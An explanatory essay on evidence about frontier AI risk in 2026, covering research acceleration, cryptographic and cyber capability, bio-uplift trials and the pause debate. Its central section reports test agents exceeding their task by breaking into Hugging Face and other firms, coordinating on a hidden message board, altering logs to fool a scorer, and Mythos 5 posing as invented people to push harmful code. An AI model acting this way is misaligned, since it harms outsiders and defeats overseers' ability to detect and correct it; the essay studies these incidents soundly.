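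Surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them can also be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

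### Has progress sped up?

METR tried to measure the rate directly by examining Anthropic's research for eleven weeks between August and October. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The first three figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the last comes from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

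| What METR looked at | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier period | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| A leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report | 1.97 times |

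METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

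These decimals matter because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for acceleration. In August it told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa reported that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

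Anthropic compared its research progress with what it would have achieved without AI, whereas METR's main figure compares recent progress with past progress, whatever the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Someone can therefore accept METR's main estimate and still deny that AI has doubled the speed of research. Because the margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8, people can dispute whether a threshold of exactly 2 has been met.

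### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last, until capability far exceeds human level. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that one is near. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to become self-sustaining.

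A simple model makes the claim easier to follow. Suppose that each unit of progress made by people and chips improves AI enough to produce k further units, which produce k times as much again. The total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Naam's estimate corresponds to a k between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only 11% to 25% to the progress people would have made anyway.

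METR's later figures suggest stronger feedback. If AI causes 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it contributes 0.72 of every 1.9 units of progress, so k is about 0.38. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3, which would put k at about 0.18 or 0.53. The low figure matches Naam's estimate, and the high one is still well below 1. The calculation is crude because it assumes that k stays the same, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether k will rise or fall.

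Naam expects diminishing returns. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's argument that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement speeds research up by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they likewise find that each unit of it costs more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find.

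Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, which is now harder to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models can still see an unchanged pace apart from one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos. He thinks that reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam had acknowledged that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

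The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects k to rise. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He says that in both fields a model can make thousands of attempts and check its answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

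Patel's comparison depends on how much of AI research can be checked that easily. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is good evidence that some of the work still needs human judgement. It is weaker evidence about how long that will last, because the tests did not include the stronger models inside the companies.

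Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's own measure of automation and got a similar date. He forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Todd's forecast is about how much of the research Claude will do, and even full automation would not cause an intelligence explosion if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

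Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's post, suspects the whole debate is the wrong one to have. He wrote in his introduction to the post that models are already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be superhuman in most or all, whether or not their progress explodes. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. This distinction helps explain why people who agree about what AI will eventually do can disagree about whether there is an emergency.

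Smith has a strong point about drafting a trigger. Doubling the pace of progress lowers the trigger in the earlier example from 1/8 of the dangerous level to 1/64, even if Naam is right about everything else. An explosion would matter more for choosing a measure, because inspectors and courts could not keep up with it.

### Breaking codes

The second capability is cyberattack, and the evidence for it includes new discoveries as well as test scores. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The reduced version has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected systems in use.

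By December, that was no longer true of every discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share the flaws. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They are moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

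Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, announced on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA's own notice that day described a "significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They could both be true, because a spy who records encrypted messages today can decrypt them years later, so a weakness may endanger state secrets long before it endangers anyone's bank account.

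Outsiders cannot judge how serious the flaws are, although The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies also did not explain how much of the work their models did alone. But two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third could probably do the same, and keeping the methods secret may only delay that. The companies similarly noted that American labs are not the only ones.

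Finding a mathematical flaw is also different from breaking into a network, which takes many steps against defenders who may notice. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced at the start of September that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest warning level. OpenAI said it would still release the model broadly soon, but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025, OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level. It may have changed the rule since then, or judged its safeguards good enough. Either way, a restricted release is a much milder response than most readers of the 2025 promise would have expected.

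### A botnet within a year?

A botnet is a network of computers that someone controls without their owners' consent. In 2016, the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, mainly by trying factory passwords, and used them to knock major websites offline. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

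This forecast describes what a swarm could do between March and September 2027, and Amodei gives no probability that one will do it. He reasons from the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He argues that a swarm with the same disposition and greater ability could have done catastrophic damage, and that ability is growing faster than before.

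If capability doubles every four months, it will be about three times higher after six months and eight times higher after a year. If it doubles every two months, it will be eight times higher after six months and 64 times higher after a year. But nobody has published an estimate of how far the Hugging Face agents were from being able to take over the internet, so we cannot tell whether an eightfold increase would be enough.

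Other warnings support the part of the forecast that says models will soon have the necessary skills. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Both groups were mainly worried about people using AI to attack, so their warnings provide little evidence about whether a swarm would use those skills unprompted.

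The claim that the swarm's control would be "persistent" is the least supported part of the forecast. A swarm would have to keep control of the machines while their owners, software companies and governments tried to remove it, probably with AI of their own. Defenders can also disconnect or rebuild computers. An attacker that held half the internet for a day would do great damage without causing a lasting loss of control.

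The predicted damage also limits which measures the forecast can justify. At hundreds of billions of dollars, it is less than the $0.93 trillion cost of the year-long national pause in the earlier worked example, so preventing the botnet would not by itself justify that pause, even if the pause were certain to work. Much cheaper steps, such as keeping agents in tests off the live internet, would pay for themselves. The case for doing more rests on Amodei's further claim that the damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful. He used that claim to argue for pacing rather than a halt to training.

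### Help with biological weapons

Most evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from trials that compare people working with AI to people working without it. In one that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic added safeguards only because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI did the same two months later, when it rated its ChatGPT agent "high" for biological capability.

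Making a working virus is harder than writing a plan for one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of practical skill that the research group Active Site ran with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but none of the differences was statistically significant.

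This result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. It would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. With the tasks pooled, the best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

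The two trials are compatible, because a model may know what to do and explain it well while a beginner still contaminates the samples. The remaining barrier would then be laboratory skill, which better text answers would not remove. But a model that could watch someone work and correct their mistakes might remove it, so a trial of text advice cannot show what later systems will do. Officials would also worry most about people with some training. Someone with a biology degree but no experience of viruses might gain more from the same advice than a novice would.

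### Capability, danger and what outsiders can see

A model can cross a capability threshold without being very dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because an early warning should come before the danger does.

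A capability can cause a catastrophe only if someone wants to misuse it or the model pursues harmful aims of its own, and that person or model has access to the capability and a way past the defences. Each of these conditions can change while test scores stay the same. OpenAI can limit who uses Astra's cyber abilities, but a thief who stole the model's files could undo that limit overnight. The flaws in cryptography existed before anyone found them, and finding them makes people safer if defenders replace the weak systems before attackers learn to exploit them.

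Outsiders also see capability late. The discoveries in cryptography came from models that nobody outside the companies could use, and the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only if you count its unreleased models. Even a released model can do more for its developer than for the public, because the developer can run it on far more compute than customers can afford. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates the difference at something like 10,000 times.

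METR saw more than any other outsider has described seeing, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Readers also cannot check its conclusions against the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. Elected officials could then examine the evidence, and Anthropic's competitors would not see it as long as the officials kept it secret.

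Until someone in government has that access, any trigger based on public models needs a larger margin. If a company uses a model for four months before releasing it, and capability doubles every four months, outside testers see only half of the existing capability. A government that needs a year to respond would then have to set its trigger at 1/16 of the dangerous level instead of 1/8. If capability doubles every two months, outside testers see only a quarter, and the trigger would have to be 1/256 instead of 1/64.

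## Reading signs that AI systems escape control

Capable models can also do damage that nobody asked for. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that a model had entered outsiders' computer systems during a test. In the same period, a British government institute caught models trying to deceive real people. In the best-documented cases, the tests measured hacking skill, so the models had instructions to attack something. The questions to answer are why they attacked systems outside the test and whether they would do so again with safeguards in place.

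### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were to work without internet access or contact with one another. It left off some of the safeguards its customers' models have, to measure what the models could do. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

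Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later worked at OpenAI's offices to reconstruct what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. The agent noticed that other agents were downloading software from the same internal store and that it could leave messages there. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

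The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, and OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted flags made that way. But the agents had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that a scorer would also examine the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had never installed. Some tried to swap the software they were attacking for an easier version, some tried to alter the records, and others looked for clues to how the scorer worked. That search led them to Hugging Face, which stores data from similar tests.

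On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. OpenAI says they reached dozens of servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test data to a public page. Early on 12 July, most of the agents abruptly stopped, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

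Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had full administrator access to a group of research computers. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it realised that its agents were behind the intrusion that Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

### What the agents wrote as they worked

Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding what they were allowed to do. One noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in. A few refused. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was going on. It found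 between three and six, none of which did so.

METR also had software classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were looking for information about the scorer, but 66 also had a broader interest in gaining logins or access to shared systems. This broader interest bears more directly on loss of control. One old argument about misaligned AI is that a system may start collecting access and resources whatever its goal is, because they help with almost any goal. Many of these agents were interested in gaining access even though their goal was only to pass a test.

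The agents showed much less interest in preserving themselves. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. This counts against the idea that an AI will cling to its own survival. But a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for it may be harder to contain than selfish agents.

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. The alterations METR found were small trials. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely wrote about deceiving people, although some gave harmful uploads innocent-looking descriptions. This is only mildly reassuring, because a record altered to fool a scorer can also mislead a human investigator.

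### The warnings OpenAI missed

An agent left a note for other agents as early as 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

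On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the software store. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI let testing resume. The leaders who handled the crash did not know what the message board meant. By 8 July, agents had built a new one.

OpenAI looked for the cause in the model's training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents probed off-limits systems and sent one another unauthorised messages increasingly often. Training had rewarded some of the probing. The July behaviour therefore looks more like a habit the company had taught by accident than a freak event.

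The missing safeguards also made a large difference. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A monitor running in July would probably have done worse, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

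### How much METR could check

METR's team had six days at OpenAI and could not read all the transcripts, which often ran to millions of words or word-pieces each, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious.

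OpenAI also set the dates of the investigation, which ended on 13 July. The most important period for judging loss of control came afterwards, when agents gained administrator access to the company's own computers. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of that week. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. METR still had far more access than outsiders usually get, and its account of the first week is detailed enough that readers could have spotted a falsely reassuring version from OpenAI.

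### Four more incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August the company found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet.

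| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs, downloaded user data and deleted records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
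| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated outside system | Part of a replica of the internet, until it realised otherwise and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after trying to abandon the task | Machines set up for the exercise |

At first Anthropic blamed the configuration error, since the models had written that their targets were not real. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had changed the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from various points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were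 much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The one good outcome also appears to have been lucky. When researchers used the same method to restart the internal research model from the point where it had backed off, it backed off again only about 5% of the time.

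A choice Anthropic made during training probably contributed. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the training for one included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the version without this training much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks this was a mistake.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence in the four cases. METR has agreed to investigate the cases independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

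### Fake people in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in late July. Its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. They allowed internet access and left the developers' filters off to find out the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the test, in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

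In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people online to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public notes offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

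A security alert on 28 July led staff to the activity, and they ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without going outside its bounds. That mistake cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not thought that models trained to behave well would need that instruction.

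In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, for which they rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is strong evidence against the most innocent explanation, that the model misbehaved only because it thought nobody could get hurt. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

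According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions "impacted real people and organizations", though AISI found no resulting harm. The British test is the clearest case from that summer of a model trying to mislead people rather than software.

### How common is this?

CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a similar incident in August. The next month, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had done the same. The two cases make it hard to blame one company's training for such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents across all the major AI companies. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its cyber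 capability evaluations.

These results don't give a rate for ordinary use. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs in the British test. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six bad ones. The British runs all had an internet connection and a hard task, whereas many of Anthropic's may have had neither. Both figures depend on how often a model has an opportunity to overstep and a reason to do so.

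### Cheating that spreads

The Hugging Face records show agents overcoming one another's doubts. OpenAI describes one that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. The records cannot show whether the message board turned well-behaved agents into bad ones, because many of the agents that found it had already been looking for a way to cheat.

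OpenAI says four patterns of misalignment contributed to the incident, one of which was that agents adopted goals from one another. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample from the busiest hour, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which may have encouraged this.

If agents can draw one another in like this, a safeguard that makes bad conduct rare in each agent may not be enough. Suppose one agent in 100 would start an unauthorised project, and safeguards cut this to one in 10,000, the hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured. If a company runs 30,000 agents at once, about three would still start such a project, and the chance that at least one agent would is 95%. The company would also have to stop the other agents from finding out and joining in.

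However, an Anthropic experiment suggests that agents do not always follow bad examples. The researchers built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, including notes from other agents on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight production models they tested attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. This fits what OpenAI found in its training records and suggests that companies could prevent much of this behaviour by not rewarding cheating.

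### Are newer models better behaved?

Anthropic ran two more simulations based on the summer's incidents. In one, models faced a hacking task they could not solve within the rules. In the other, they had an ordinary computing job they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their test environment. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking task | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
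|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The second column shows a clear improvement. In the first, Mythos 5 did unusually badly, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact numbers, because the software that ran the simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour.

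In AISI's replay, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but this improvement is open to doubt because they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change.

A model's ability to recognise tests could make it look safer than it is. Suppose a model does something harmful 30% of the time when it does not suspect a test and 5% of the time when it does. If it recognises 40% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 20%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 80% of tests, they will measure 10%. Harmful behaviour would appear to have halved, even though it would be just as frequent in real use.

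In these incidents, a model's suspicion that its surroundings were artificial could also make it behave worse. Although a model has a reason to behave well if it suspects someone is judging its conduct, it may be more willing to attack victims it concludes are imaginary. In Anthropic's hacking simulation, every model that did serious harm had first written that something about the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, which supports Anthropic's explanation. So does a direct comparison in which researchers gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more practice in respecting limits. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

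Training has therefore probably helped, but nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would carry over outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test deserves less weight, because a well-behaved model and a careful deceiver would both act that way.

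### Poor containment or bad conduct?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks that these incidents are mostly about containment, and he concludes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that familiar security practices still decide the outcome. There are good reasons for this view. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and British tests, the evaluators had asked for hacking and turned off the filters that normally prevent it. Anthropic's agents would not have reached anyone if the partner had configured its network properly, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes the British case as less worrying in some ways for that reason, and because staff caught it faster.

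The damage was also limited, although "no lasting damage" slightly understates it, since a model deleted a real company's records. When Hugging Face cut off access, the remaining agents whose reasoning METR quotes did not resist. They noted that their logins had stopped working, and waited or told the other agents.

But poor containment explains only how the agents reached their targets, not why hundreds of them attacked a company that many of them recognised as outside their task, or why Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a volunteer. Containment also failed at companies with every reason to get it right. OpenAI had tested its barrier, but its agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. Containment will also have to hold against more capable models.

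The number of companies involved strengthens the case for alarm, but less than it seems to, because the incidents are not independent evidence. The leading developers all train their models by rewarding success on large numbers of tasks, so the incidents may have a single cause. If they do, every company has the problem, but a fix found by one might work for the rest.

Together, the cases are strong evidence that current agents will sometimes break rules and harm outsiders to finish a task, and that they can do it in large groups. They are much weaker evidence that agents will resist being stopped. Amodei's forecast of a persistent botnet depends on both behaviors. The agents at Hugging Face attacked for days, but they did not try to hold on to the company's servers once it had locked them out.

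### Questions for the next incident

The table lists five questions a reader can ask about another incident of this kind, along with the answers for the summer of 2026.

| Question | Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | British test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the act outside the task? | Yes, and many agents wrote that it was | Yes, although the instructions set no limits on targets | Yes, although nobody had forbidden it |
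| Did the agent persist? | For days | For 10 to 34 hours in each run | Across several runs in four days |
| Did it conceal what it did? | Often from software, rarely from people | Anthropic found no attempt | Yes, from people |
| Did it do it again after correction? | Agents rebuilt the message board after staff erased it | In replays, Mythos 5 often looked for a way around a block | The agent considered returning under a new name |
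| Could the developer stop it? | Yes, but OpenAI took 11 days to notice the new board | Yes, but nobody noticed at the time | Yes, within an hour |

The answers on correction need care because the agents that rebuilt OpenAI's message board were new and probably did not know that anyone had removed the old one. It would be much more serious if an agent understood that its developers wanted it to stop and found another way to continue. If it also hid this from them, they would neither know about the fault nor be able to correct it, and they rely on both to repair a misaligned system.

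An observer should also ask whether the usual safeguards were running. They were not running in the cases that investigators have described in detail, and this is still the best argument for calm. A similar attack by a customer's agent with every filter and monitor switched on would remove that argument, even if it did less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face.

The last question is the hardest for outsiders to answer. A company can stop an agent only if it notices the activity and still controls the machines the agent runs on. OpenAI's agents went unnoticed long enough to gain administrator access to some of those machines. After the next incident, investigators should find out whether the agents could have blocked a shutdown or altered the evidence, and no company should be able to restrict the investigation to events before the agents could have done so.

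## Judging whether the moment has come

By November 2026, everyone in this argument could read about the summer's break-ins and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, yet they drew very different conclusions. That month, the head of a safety nonprofit called for an indefinite pause, and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board warned of an AI takeover within three years. Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and the psychologist Steven Pinker published a long attack on predictions of doom. The shared evidence cannot explain these differences, so we have to look at what each person adds to it.

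### The case for stopping now

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making the labs more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. By December, Lifland was asking for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

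The group thinks researchers need many more years to learn how to make a superintelligence safe, which is far longer than the US lead over China, so no country can take that time alone.

The urgency comes from a change in the group's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* depicted it doing five months later. All six authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously saw only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

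Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, reached a similar conclusion on political grounds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and would spend the time making them more reliable and secure. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but he says the companies blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention".

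That is a reason to abandon one kind of rule, but it does not show that the blunt rule is good. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who spoke on the same panel, objected that enforcing the pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated now, because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, but it will become more accurate as training gets cheaper. People who fear surveillance therefore have a reason to prefer an early pause to a late one.

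Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also wants a halt, but the events of 2026 had little to do with that position. Yudkowsky was already calling for a worldwide shutdown in 2023. He may be right, but he would have reached the same conclusion without the summer's incidents, so his view cannot help a neutral reader decide how much those incidents prove.

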